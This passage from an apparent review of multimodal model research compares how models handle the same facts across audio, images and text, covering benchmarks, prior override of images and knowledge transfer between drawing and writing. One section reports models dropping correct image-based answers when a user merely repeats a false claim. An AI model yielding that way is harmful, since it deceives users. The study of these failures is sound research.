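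Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the left-to-right order of instruments correctly 28.8% of the time, which is close to chance. The task depends on differences between the two channels of a stereo recording, so if a model's audio input merges them, the error comes from a lack of information and not a conflicting belief. On some tasks, the model does better with sound than with video. It correctly counted repeated events, such as tennis shots, in 57.4% of recordings and 40.6% of silent videos.

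Wang and colleagues suggest that many models give little weight to ordinary sounds because their developers train them mainly on speech, often starting from an encoder designed for speech recognition. This explanation fits the results, but developers of closed models haven't published enough about their training data to confirm it.

Giving a model the picture and the matching recording together helps less than one might expect. With written options, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose only from 88.6% with images alone to 89.8% with both. Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 85.2% to 79.8%, even though the sound agreed with the picture. (The next section turns to sounds that contradict it.)

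### Whether mixed training data helps

Interleaved training data puts several modalities into one sequence, such as a conversation that moves between sounds, pictures and text. Wang and colleagues argue that such data makes models more symmetrical. They point out that Qwen2.5-Omni and the Gemini 2.5 models, which were trained on large amounts of it, do almost equally well when audio and images swap places. The difference is 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-Omni. They contrast these models with VideoLLaMA 2, which was trained on little interleaved data.

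VideoLLaMA 2 is a poor comparison, however. When matching audio with images, it scored 26.0% in one direction and 25.2% in the other, which is even more symmetrical than Qwen2.5-Omni, but only because it was guessing. Its large imbalances involve text. It scored 66.8% when it matched an image to written options and 26.5% when it matched text to image options. This could be because it wasn't trained on interleaved data, or just because it had never learned to compare four images at once.

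EchoInk-R1 is a better comparison because its developers started from Qwen2.5-Omni and trained it further on data that was not interleaved. Its average accuracy was slightly higher, at 59.2% against 58.6%, but the disparity between audio and text widened from −37.4 to −42.7, and the imbalance between audio and images grew from 2.5 points to 4.0. These changes are modest but in the direction that Wang and colleagues predict. The extra training also differed in its subject matter and its method, reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interleaving. Isolating it would require training two copies of a model on the same material, interleaved for one and separated for the other.

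### Omni models from 2026

In November 2026, Cho and Park counted how often Qwen2.5-Omni and two newer omni models gave different answers to the audio and image versions of the same XModBench question:

| | Films, music genres and singers (1,350 questions) | Positions and movement (465 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23.1% | 64.5% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 60.9% | 54.2% |

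A model that guessed at random would disagree with itself 75% of the time. Neither of the 2026 models was consistently better than the 2025 one. All three are small and had to choose an option without writing out any reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about the largest current models.

Cho and Park shuffled the answer options, and the results help explain the disagreements. On the questions about positions and movement, Gemma-4-E4B chose the same answer text after the shuffle only 36.6% of the time. It had no settled answer in either modality, so its disagreement between sound and image is not evidence of two conflicting beliefs.

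On questions of this kind, MiniCPM-o 4.5 gave the same answer text 77.7% of the time, but its answers to the audio and the image differed on 69.7% of the questions. Answers that are fairly stable within a modality but differ this often between modalities are closer to a real conflict. But a model that can't hear where a sound comes from may also settle on a wrong answer and repeat it. To rule that out, a researcher would first have to ask the model which side the sound came from, just as models in REST have to give a transcription before their answers are counted.

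## Testing what the model does when an image or sound contradicts it

The comparisons so far gave a model the same content in different forms. Other tests use a picture that contradicts what the model expects, or a recording that contradicts the text beside it. They measure how much the model relies on each conflicting source.

### Measuring which side wins

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, use the example of a picture of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. They first ask a model to complete a statement about what is on the pirate's shoulder without showing it the picture. If it answers "parrot", they have established its prior and can use the item. They then show it the picture and ask again. If the model now answers "eagle", it has followed the image, and if it still answers "parrot", it has followed its prior, which researchers call prior override.

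A win or loss doesn't show how close the decision was, so Vankadaru and DuTell also measure the margin. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every possible token a score, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The margin is

margin = score of the image's answer − score of the prior's answer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "parrot" scores 3 points more than "eagle" when there is no picture. The margin is −3, so "parrot" is about 20 times as likely. If the picture raises the margin to +1, "eagle" becomes 2.7 times as likely as "parrot", and the image outweighs the prior. If the researcher then turns the eagle grey and the margin drops to −0.5, the prior outweighs the image, although the margin is still 2.5 points higher than with no picture.

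### How often the image wins

Vankadaru and DuTell collected 2,320 conflicts from four sets, which include odd scenes like the pirate's and objects with altered colours or sizes. They tested eleven open models with eight architectures, which differ in how the image enters the language model. The main set, of odd scenes, had between 391 and 425 valid conflicts for each model. Emu3-Chat followed the image in 64.1% of them, the lowest rate, and Idefics2-8B in 81.6%, the highest. When the researchers gave three of the models a blank grey image instead, nearly all the answers that had followed the image disappeared, so those answers depended on what the picture showed.

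They also tested three commercial models in November 2026:

| How often the image won | Clear image | Strongest blur | Strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.1% | 76.1% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.0% | 84.2% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.1% | 90.8% | 92.4% |

These models wrote their own answers and ran at low reasoning settings. The researchers left out the 10 to 12% of replies to clear images that matched neither the expected answer nor what the image showed. Even if the models' prior expectations had caused all of those replies, the models would still have followed the image about 80 to 85% of the time. Current commercial models therefore seem to override a clear image less often than most of the open ones, which are much smaller, but they still do it.

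Larger open models also tend to follow the image more. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on images of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. InternVL2 followed the image 58% of the time at 8 billion parameters and 87% at 26 billion. Qwen2-VL followed it 75% of the time at 7 billion and 96% at 72 billion. LLaVA-1.5's rate stayed at 91% when its size nearly doubled.

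### Clarity and prior strength

Vankadaru and DuTell tested whether a model is more likely to follow an image when the image is clearer and the prior is weaker. They fitted this formula to each model's decisions:

logit P(image wins) = a · log(clarity) − b · (prior strength) + c

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. For a blur of radius σ pixels, clarity is 1/(1 + σ²). Prior strength is the expected answer's lead, in points, when there is no image. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, b is 0.22, so each extra point of prior strength cuts the odds that the model follows the image by about 20%. With a at 0.31, the strongest blur, which has a radius of 8 pixels, cuts those odds by about 73%.

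Both effects were clear in ten of the eleven models, but the effect of the prior was uncertain in Gemma-3-12B. The effects appear independent. In seven models, the strongest blur reduced the image's win rate by 20 to 48 percentage points whether the prior was weak, medium or strong. Image clarity also mattered for all three commercial models, but the effect of the prior was statistically clear only for GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers had to estimate the commercial models' priors from the open models, which may have hidden an effect in the other two.

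However, clarity and prior strength are weak predictors of what a model will do with any particular picture. Together they explained only 3 to 10% of the deviance, a measure of prediction error, on conflicts that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. Given one conflict where the model followed the image and one where it didn't, the formula correctly identified which was which 60 to 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

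The experiment also showed that blurring a full-size picture can be a poor test, because many models shrink a picture before they process it, and shrinking removes most of the blur. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred full-size pictures, clarity seemed to have almost no effect on three of the models. When they shrank the pictures before blurring them, the value of *a* in those models rose from nearly zero to more than 0.3.

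### Which part of the image matters

In the pirate picture, only the eagle contradicts the prior. Vankadaru and DuTell tested whether the model's answer depends on the contradicting object or on the whole scene by editing the object and its surroundings separately. Blurring only the object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 points. Turning the object grey also lowered the margin in most models, while turning an equal area elsewhere grey changed it by at most 0.13.

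Restoring only the object in a fully blurred picture had the opposite effect, raising the image's win rate by 10 to 35 points in all nine models the researchers tested. Restoring an equal area elsewhere made little difference.

When the object was already clear, sharpening it or raising its contrast didn't increase the image's win rate in any of the nine models. Cropping the picture to the object lowered the rate in eight of them, perhaps because the crop removed useful context. Better image quality can therefore recover evidence lost to blur, but it won't stop a model from overriding an image that is already clear.

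These results may not hold for ordinary photographs. On yes-or-no questions about such photographs, turning the relevant object grey moved the margin about as much as turning everything else grey. The prior on those questions was mostly a bias toward answering yes or toward answering no, so the object had less to contradict.

### From the image to the answer

Vankadaru and DuTell traced how the eagle affects the answer by running a model on the original picture but replacing some of its hidden states with those from a grey version. If the replacement lowered the margin as much as using the grey picture did, those hidden states carried the evidence.

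The evidence was at the image positions in the early layers and mostly at the last position, where the model forms its answer, in the late layers. The shift happened between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, depending on the model. It happened at about the same depth when the picture agreed with the prior, so models don't seem to have a separate process for handling conflicts.

The researchers then looked for the attention heads, components that move information between positions, that carry information from the image into the answer. It was much easier to make the models ignore an image than to make them follow it. When the researchers disabled the 20 most important heads, seven of the eight architectures stopped following the image in 4 to 25% of the conflicts where they had followed it. When they amplified those heads, the models switched to following the image in only 12 to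 33% of the conflicts where they had not. On a second set of conflicts, amplifying the chosen heads worked better than amplifying random ones in only five of nine models, and it also made models stop following the image in some conflicts where they had previously followed it.

Misperception explains some of the cases where a model answers from prior knowledge instead of the input, but probably not most of them. When the model did this in Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' test, a simple classifier could still read the banana's colour in the image from the model's early layers, about as accurately as when the model answered from the image. So the colour reached the language backbone, but a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

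*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models' perception by asking them directly about what an image shows. One picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, with the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." A model whose prior favors "volleyball" may fill in that word despite the picture. In cases where Gemma 3 4B followed its prior instead of the picture, it scored 92.9% on questions like "Is soccer being played in the image?" and 87.5% on questions like "Are the women playing soccer?"

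Fang and colleagues conclude that Gemma often recognises the right evidence and then overrides it. But the right answer to all of those questions is yes, and Gemma scored only 16.1% on questions where the right answer is no, such as "Are the women playing volleyball?" A model that said yes to everything would produce much the same pattern. At best, Gemma accepted both the true claim and the false one, which is not a stable belief in either.

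### False text beside a true image

A model may also receive a true image together with text that contradicts it. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) took 920 questions about photographs that all eleven of their models had answered correctly, then argued for a wrong answer. For example, if the highest bird in a photograph was flying, they might insist that it was sitting. Some of their messages only repeated the claim, while others offered false reasoning, claimed expertise or appealed to emotion.

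After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. The models varied widely:

| Accuracy after one message | Repetition | False reasoning | Average of all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8% | 42.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.3% |

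GPT-4o gave way far more often when the user simply insisted than when the user made an argument about the picture, so it seems to have been deferring to the user more than weighing evidence. A prompt telling the commercial models to check the image carefully raised their average accuracy by 4.4 to 8.6 points. All the models tested are from 2025 or earlier and ran without extended reasoning.

The experiment lacks a comparison that would show whether the image matters. The researchers could have replaced each photograph with a typed description and sent the same false message. If the models accepted it just as often, the cause would be general deference, not modality. A neutral message such as "Are you sure?" would also show how many answers change under any challenge.

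In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tested four small open models without a user arguing with them. They gave each model a picture and a passage that supported different answers, such as a photograph of a blue sky and a description of a grey one. They then blurred the picture, replaced words in the passage with random ones, or did both. The models shifted gradually towards whichever source was less degraded.

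Barua and colleagues wanted to know whether a model follows text because the text gives it stronger evidence or because it is biased towards text. They measured the model's preference between the two answers with neither source, with each source alone, and with both. The evidence from a source is how far it moves the preference on its own. Their formula for the preference with both is

preference = prior + β_T · (text evidence) + β_V · (image evidence)

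The weights β_T and β_V show how much each source counts when both are present. If both weights are 1, the model adds the evidence from the two sources. The fitted formula explained 69 to 86% of the variation in preferences on new examples with new combinations of damage. A rule that followed only the more convincing source did much worse.

On questions about everyday scenes, the text evidence for Qwen3.5-4B was on average 2.88 times as strong as the image evidence, but the model gave text only 0.675 times as much weight as images. Multiplying the two gives 1.94, so the text had nearly twice the influence of the image despite the model's bias towards images. The text evidence was stronger partly because the passage stated its answer outright, while the model had to interpret the picture.

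This is good evidence that models combine the two sources in a regular way, but it doesn't show that their trust is justified, because the formula measures evidence by how the model reacts to it. If a model is too easily convinced by any passage it reads, the formula counts that bias as strong text evidence.

### When sound, video and text disagree

In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave ten omni models a sentence, a picture and a recording, each on an unrelated subject, and asked what the example was "mainly about". Eight of the ten chose the picture more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the picture in 72% of cases and the text in 7%. No model chose the recording more than about a fifth of the time.

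These are preferences rather than errors, because the question has no right answer. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) uses questions that can be marked right or wrong. Each item starts with a video, a recording and a text about the same thing, such as a guitar, and a question that requires knowing a fact about it. The researchers then replace one, two or all three inputs with material about other things. The answer options include declining to answer, and human annotators decided when that was the right choice. The benchmark has 4,080 items, made by combining 255 questions with eight patterns of replacement, each in a real and a computer-generated version.

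The results for the computer-generated version, without written reasoning, were:

| Inputs replaced | Average accuracy, ten models | People declined | Gemini 2.5 declined | Gemini 2.0 declined | Phi-4 declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| One | 81.2% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 18.2% | 4.6% |
| Two | 61.6% | 1.2% | 20.0% | 43.8% | 10.1% |
| All three | 52.6% | 97.6% | 59.6% | 81.4% | 18.4% |

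Al Nazi and colleagues conclude that models decline to answer too often when one good input remains and too rarely when none does. The second criticism is well founded. The first is less convincing, because a model that receives three unrelated inputs has no obvious way to know which is the original, so declining may be sensible. People could probably tell because only the original input pointed to one of the listed answers. When the researchers removed the answer options for two Qwen models, accuracy with two of the three inputs replaced fell by more than 60 points.

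Confidence barely fell when the inputs conflicted. As the number of replaced inputs rose from none to three, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 60.0%, but its average confidence in its chosen answer fell only from 99.7% to 96.9%. Reasoning in writing brought eight of the ten models closer to the rate at which people declined to answer, but it also pushed most models' confidence to nearly 100%. Part of that rise is probably an artefact, because once a model has written out its conclusion, the answer letter that follows is easy to predict.

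In this test, models relied most on text. Replacing only the text lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 points, compared with 6.1 for replacing the video and almost nothing for the sound. This seems to contradict Yan and colleagues, but their text was a short sentence, while Al Nazi and colleagues used longer descriptions. MiniCPM-o 2.6 mostly followed the picture in Yan and colleagues' test and relied most on text in this one, so a model doesn't always rely most on the same modality.

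In both tests, the models neglected sound. People identified the subject from the recording alone about 93% of the time, but the models averaged 36.4% when the recording was the only original input. The main fault is that models are bad at recognising sounds other than speech, so giving those sounds little weight is probably right.

### When overriding an image is a mistake

It is sometimes rational for a model to trust its prior expectations over an image. Suppose a pirate's bird is 20 times as likely to be a parrot as an eagle, and a model detects an eagle in a clear picture of the bird. If the model detects an eagle in 90% of pictures of eagles and 1% of pictures of parrots, the picture favours an eagle by 90 to 1. Combined with the prior, the odds are 90 to 20, or 4.5 to 1, in favour of an eagle, so the model should say "eagle". If blur reduces the picture's evidence to 5 to 1, the odds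 become 4 to 1 in favour of a parrot, and "parrot" is the better answer.

A model that follows blurred images less often may therefore be weighing evidence soundly. It is more suspicious when the model contradicts a clear image, but to call that a fault, we need to know how well the model can tell the two objects apart. A researcher could measure this with pictures of eagles and parrots on plain backgrounds, at the same size and clarity as in the conflict. If the model almost never confuses them there but still reports a parrot when the pirate has an eagle on his shoulder, it is giving the prior too much weight. Vankadaru and DuTell did not test whether their models weighted the evidence optimally.

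A model's score also depends on the mix of pictures in the test. A model that always trusted the image would score perfectly on a test made only of conflicts, but it would do badly on blurred pictures of ordinary scenes. When Vankadaru and DuTell changed three models' internal states to counter their default answers on real photographs, accuracy rose on photographs that contradicted the default and fell on those that agreed with it, and overall accuracy fell slightly. A fair test should include conflicts, ordinary scenes and unclear images in known proportions, and score models on their accuracy across all of them.

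Where the true answer is a number, researchers can calculate the best weighting directly. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine models to estimate lengths, positions and distances from text, from images and from both. If the errors from the two sources are unbiased and independent, the best weight for the text estimate is

w = (1/σ²_text) ÷ (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image)

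where σ² is the variance of the errors. If the variance is 1 for text and 4 for images, text should get 80% of the weight. GPT-5 Mini estimated distances in a maze almost perfectly from text and much less well from images, so it should have nearly ignored the image when it had both. It still gave the image too much weight. Llama-4 Maverick, a less accurate model, combined the two sources better than the formula. High accuracy in each modality therefore doesn't guarantee sound weighing between them.

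As with the stripeless zebra, how much a model should rely on its prior also depends on the wording of the question. If a user asks what is on this pirate's shoulder, rather than what pirates usually keep there, the model should use its prior only to the extent that the picture is unclear. Overriding a clear picture is then a fault, even if relying on the prior usually helps with poor images. Changing an answer because a user has merely repeated a false claim is even harder to defend, since the user has given no new evidence about the picture.

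Confidence can also help tell the two apart. A model that weighs evidence soundly should become less confident when its sources conflict, even if its answer stays the same. An answer of "parrot" with 60% confidence, rather than 97%, at least suggests that the model has detected something in the picture that doesn't fit, and it gives the user a reason to check.

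## Testing whether a fact learned in one modality can be used in another

The tests described so far usually included the relevant content in the model's input. Other tests check whether a model that learned a fact from pictures can state it with no picture present, or whether it can draw a fact it has only read. Ordinary facts don't work well for this, because a model may have learned the colour of bananas from photographs, captions or both. Researchers therefore invent facts and control how the model learns them.

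A researcher could train a model on requests for a picture of Arvenbrock's jersey, each paired with an image of a jersey bearing the number 10. No training text would mention the number. The researcher would then ask for a new picture, to check that the model had learned the fact, and ask in text, "What number is on Arvenbrock's jersey?" A model with one belief about the jersey should draw a 10 and write "10".

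To interpret a model's wrong answers, researchers need to compare its score with what guessing would produce, and with its score on reworded requests in the modality where it learned the fact. If the model also fails the reworded requests, the problem is at least partly that it learned the fact too narrowly, regardless of modality. Most of the studies below include the comparison with guessing, but few test reworded requests.

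### Posters and faces

In October 2025, Aerni and colleagues measured the gap they call modal aphasia. They asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. About 6% of the details they checked were wrong in the drawings, compared with 45% in the descriptions. In describing the poster for the second Harry Potter film, the model gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which appear on the poster or in the model's drawing.

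The marking was somewhat unfair to text. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a checklist for each poster, which the researchers corrected by hand. The checklists included items about invented details, such as "Snape should not be present", and only the descriptions contained such inventions. In the one round of marking that Aerni and colleagues publish in full, leaving out these items reduces the errors to 43 of 122 details (35%) for descriptions and 6 of 122 (5%) for drawings. Many of the remaining errors in the descriptions were omissions, but 24 were details the descriptions got wrong, compared with three in the drawings, so the gap doesn't depend on the marking.

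The test used only nine posters and one commercial model, which is a small sample. Aerni and colleagues chose detailed, well-known posters, and when ChatGPT-5 produced several images, they kept the most accurate one. They couldn't repeat the test on Gemini 2.5 Flash Image or Grok because both failed to reproduce the posters. ChatGPT-5's design isn't public, so its images may come partly from a separate network.

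Their experiments on two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, avoid that last problem. The researchers created 600 portraits of invented people, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories. They trained each model to draw the right portrait from a name. They changed only the language backbone during training, so the models must have stored what they learned in it. Both models drew the right features about three times as often as they picked them in multiple-choice questions, where they scored barely above the 20% or so expected from guessing.

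Harmon is weak at text in general, which could have lowered its score. To check this, Aerni and colleagues asked the same multiple-choice questions but included a description of the portrait, with the features in German. Harmon then scored well above chance, so weak language skills can't fully explain its failure to describe the faces from memory.

In another experiment, the researchers taught the models made-up words for colours, patterns, shapes and positions, using 672 of 840 possible combinations. The models could then draw the other 168, so they had learned more than whole pictures. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right position in about 97% of its images, yet did worse than guessing when asked which position each word meant.

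### Facts shown only in pictures

One weakness of these experiments is that the models practised drawing but not answering questions about what they had learned. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by adding 10,000 typed questions on unrelated subjects to the training. Its method, Knowledge Transfer Probing, uses 350 invented facts, 50 in each of seven categories, with about 25 pictures per fact. The researchers published results for three unified models in October 2026.

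SenseNova-U1 did best:

| Fact shown only in pictures | Guessing | Drawn correctly | Answered correctly in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two countries is larger | 50.0% | 98.0% | 68.0% |
| Shape of a badge | 20.0% | 98.0% | 20.0% |
| Number on a jersey | about 0% | 88.0% | 0.0% |
| Title of a book | about 0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Number of objects in a collection | 25.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% |
| Colour of a font | 16.7% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
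| Arrangement of stripes on a flag | about 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 16.0% | 61.1% | 20.0% |

The other two models answered correctly less often than expected from guessing. BAGEL drew 31.4% of the facts correctly and answered 8.9% correctly, while GLM-Omni drew 54.0% correctly and answered 14.6% correctly. Scores below the guessing rate are possible because the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

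Li and colleagues conclude that some knowledge passes directly from pictures to text, but their evidence is thin. SenseNova-U1 beat guessing mainly on the sizes of countries, where it answered 34 of 50 questions correctly and guessing would give about 25. Luck alone would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time, but the researchers made a dozen such comparisons across the three models, which makes it more likely that at least one high score was due to luck. In the other six categories together, SenseNova-U1 averaged 12.0%, and guessing would give 10.3%.

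The evidence that facts can fail to pass from pictures to text is much stronger. SenseNova-U1 drew 44 of 50 jersey numbers correctly but gave none correctly in writing. The comparison favours drawing, though, because Li and colleagues took their drawing requests from the training examples, while the typed questions were new to the model. Some of the gap may therefore come from the model's familiarity with the drawing requests.

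### Training the model to connect the two

Li and colleagues then tried to teach the models to use in text what they had learned from pictures. They split the facts in half and added typed questions and answers about one half to the training data. In another version, they also added interleaved examples, in which the model draws the object, comments on what the drawing shows and then answers, all in one response. They tested the models on the other half of the facts, which still appeared only in pictures.

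| Correct answers in text | Pictures only | With typed answers added | With interleaved examples too | Same model, drawing before it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 8.9% | 15.4% | 17.1% | 20.6% |
| GLM-Omni | 14.6% | 12.6% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 20.0% | 28.0% | 28.6% | 34.9% |

The first column covers all 350 facts and the others cover only the 175 in the test half, so small differences between them mean little. BAGEL's improvement in text may not reflect any transfer, because 17.1% is about what guessing would give. The model may have learned only what kinds of answer were possible.

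Some of the other gains are too large for that explanation. With both kinds of extra training, SenseNova-U1's accuracy rose from 20% to 84% on questions about badge shapes and from 68% to 96% on questions about countries. GLM-Omni's accuracy rose to 64% on shapes and from zero to 40% on flags. The models had never received a typed answer about any of these particular objects, so they must have drawn on what they learned from the pictures.

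Li and colleagues report that interleaved examples helped all three models more than typed answers alone, but the difference was one question out of 175 in SenseNova-U1 and three in BAGEL. Only GLM-Omni improved substantially, by 25 questions. Its gain disappeared when the researchers kept the interleaved examples but stopped training the model on the pictures in them, so practice at drawing within the answer seems to have mattered.

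After either kind of training, all three models still answered none of the jersey number or book title questions correctly in the test half, although they answered most correctly in the half with typed answers. SenseNova-U1 also got worse at colours and counts. Models may connect pictures more easily to a handful of possible words, such as five shapes, than to any number from 0 to 99 or any title.

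Letting the models draw before answering recovered some of the jersey numbers. GLM-Omni answered 36% of the jersey questions correctly, SenseNova-U1 20% and BAGEL 4%. Accuracy on book titles stayed at zero. Aerni and colleagues had earlier sought the same benefit by telling ChatGPT-5 to visualise each poster before describing it. That failed, but ChatGPT-5 couldn't produce an image while it reasoned.

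Li and colleagues also found that a model was usually more likely to answer a question correctly if it had drawn the fact correctly. With interleaved training, SenseNova-U1 answered 44% of the questions about facts it had drawn correctly and 8% of the others. The kind of fact may explain most of this difference, because shapes and sizes account for 45 of its 50 correct answers, and the model was already good at drawing both. The researchers would have to compare facts within a category to show that drawing a fact correctly makes it easier to state.

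### Facts taught in text

Models also have trouble using facts learned from text when they generate images. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes *UniSandbox*, a set of tests in which researchers trained models on written profiles of invented characters. One character, Kaelorix, is a blond boy who likes strawberries and sunflowers. After checking in text that the models had learned the profiles, the researchers asked for pictures, such as one of Kaelorix's favourite fruit.

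Blip3o drew the right thing 20% of the time, Qwen-Image 13%, BAGEL 10% and Janus-Pro 3%. When BAGEL wrote out its reasoning first, it scored 63%. It could evidently retrieve the fact in text and then draw it, but usually didn't when asked only for a picture.

BAGEL behaved in much the same way on tasks that required no new facts, such as drawing as many erasers as the result of 3 − 2. Across similar sums and simple substitution puzzles, it averaged 2.8% when it drew immediately and 50.8% when it reasoned in writing first. This resembles the skipped reasoning that Sun and colleagues found when models received questions as images. A failure to draw Kaelorix's strawberries is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored separate versions of the fact for text and pictures.

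Written reasoning helped much less when the request gave a character's attributes and the model had to draw the character, with BAGEL's score rising only from zero to 15%. Niu and colleagues compare this with the reversal curse, in which a language model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". Aerni and colleagues say modal aphasia may have a similar cause, because training data tends to present a fact in one form more than another. For example, a web page may follow a film's title with its poster but not with a description of the poster.

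In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed facts that models had already learned. They used knowledge editing, which alters selected parameters so that a model completes a sentence differently, for instance saying that apples are blue. Their benchmark, UniKE, contains 2,971 edits to facts about colours, sizes, occupations, locations and other attributes. After each edit, they asked the edited model for a picture without mentioning the new fact, and another model judged whether the picture showed it.

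The best result for images was 18.5%, from BLIP3o-4B with an editing method called PMET. The same edited model completed 76.3% of the sentences with the new fact. (The 92% text score that Gao and colleagues highlight comes from a different model and covers only relations, such as a person's occupation.)

UniKE also shows how much of this gap exists within text. The 76.3% score uses the same sentence as the edit and counts a completion as correct if its first token matches the new fact. When asked to reason in its own words before drawing, BLIP3o-4B stated the new fact only 53.2% of the time, and 19.3% of the resulting pictures showed it. So about 23 of the 57 points between the sentence score and this picture score were lost before the model drew anything. Across the three models, placing the edited object in a realistic scene cut success at sentence completion by roughly 70%. Even in text,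 most of the edits changed how a model completed a particular sentence without changing its belief.

The remaining loss involves the pictures themselves. Writing out the fact first raised Ovis-U1's image score from 9.7% to 28.3%, the largest gain in the study, but many pictures still didn't match what the model had just written. Some facts are also hard to show. A uniform can show that someone is a firefighter, but few pictures can show who created something, and Gao and colleagues found that edits about creators were among the least likely to appear in images. An edit can also conflict with what the image generator has already learned, such as that apples are red. Tests that use invented characters avoid this problem.

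### Answering the same question in words or pictures

The gap also appears with facts that models learned in their ordinary training. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GapEval, a test of 646 questions that a model can answer either in text or with an image. For example, a model might have to name the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* or produce a photograph of him.

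On questions of world knowledge, BAGEL answered 88.2% correctly in text, 58.5% in images, and 52.2% in both. It got 94.4% right in at least one form, and its cross-modality failure rate, the share of those questions it got wrong in the other form, was 45%. If its successes in the two forms were unrelated, it would have got 51.6% right in both, so whether BAGEL knew an answer in text barely predicted whether it could draw it.

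This may reflect BAGEL's drawing ability more than its knowledge. It may have learned that the author is Gabriel García Márquez but be unable to draw a recognisable likeness. A researcher could check by asking BAGEL to draw each subject by name, including García Márquez, and excluding any that it can't draw recognisably.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also combine the results into a gap score from 0 to 100, meant to adjust for question difficulty. The score is hard to interpret. On questions about numbers of objects, the model EMU3.5 was right 3% of the time in text and never in images, yet its gap score was 93. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 has the lowest overall score, 50.6, but the published examples pair its images with text from GPT-5-mini, so the score may not describe a single model.

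In a second experiment, the researchers taught or changed about 100 facts in three open models. Some changes swapped one object for another, such as a microwave oven for a rice cooker. Training a model to name the objects in pictures barely affected what it drew, and training it to draw them barely affected what it named. The model Show-o learned to give the new names within a few thousand training steps but took much longer to learn to draw the new objects. After a short training run, a model could therefore seem unable to use a fact when drawing, when it has only begun to learn it.

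### Recognising a person from a photograph or a description

Facts transfer more readily when the model always answers in text and only the input changes. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, taught Gemma 3 the names of 100 invented people. One copy of the model learned them from photographs and another from written descriptions. The researchers then tested both copies with new photographs and descriptions of the same people.

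The copy trained on descriptions named everyone correctly from a new description and about 35% of people from a photograph. The copy trained on photographs named everyone correctly from a photograph and 62% to 68% of people from a description. Guessing among 100 names would be right 1% of the time, so both copies could use much of what they had learned in one modality in the other, though far from all of it.

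These scores are much higher than most in the drawing tests. One likely reason is that a photograph and a description can lead to the same name through shared features, such as red hair and glasses, whereas a model that has learned to draw a 10 has to produce the answer in a form it never practised. Another possibility is that image generation relies on finer detail. *What Generation Knows* (Ru, Lian and colleagues, 2026) found that the generation side of six unified models registers small visual changes that the understanding side misses. The studies used different models and facts, so they don't settle which explanation is right.

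Larger versions of Gemma 3 named more people from both kinds of input, but for a given accuracy in the modality they had learned from, larger and smaller versions did about equally well in the other. Training on different examples each time also improved accuracy without improving the rate of transfer to the other modality. Additional training on captioned pictures of similar invented people did improve that rate. Captioned photographs of everyday scenes didn't help, and neither did prompts telling the model to recall what it had learned in the other modality.

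Wen and colleagues also tried to replace the names learned by the copy trained on photographs, teaching it new ones using only descriptions. It largely stopped giving the old names for descriptions but mostly kept giving them for photographs. Someone who corrects a model in text and checks the correction only in text could therefore miss that the model still gives the old answer for pictures.

Another of their experiments found a failure that involved only text. They taught a model to name people from descriptions and to give each named person's favourite number. It did each task almost perfectly, but when given a description and asked for that person's number, it was right only 11% of the time. The copy that had learned names from photographs gave the right number from a photograph 65% of the time. Facts added by brief extra training may be poorly connected to one another in any modality.

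Training a model from scratch avoids that limitation. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on varying proportions of text, image description and image generation. Adding text improved both image understanding and image generation, and adding image description improved generation. Adding image generation had little effect on text or image description. The experiments measured general skill rather than knowledge of particular facts, but the results agree with Li and colleagues' finding that little of what a model learns from generating images carries over to its text answers.

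### Whether a model believes what it can only draw

Suppose a model always draws Arvenbrock's jersey with a 10 but never writes "10" when asked for the number. Under the working definition, it doesn't believe the number is 10, because its tendency to answer that way depends on how someone asks. But it has clearly learned something about the jersey, since no one told it to draw a 10.

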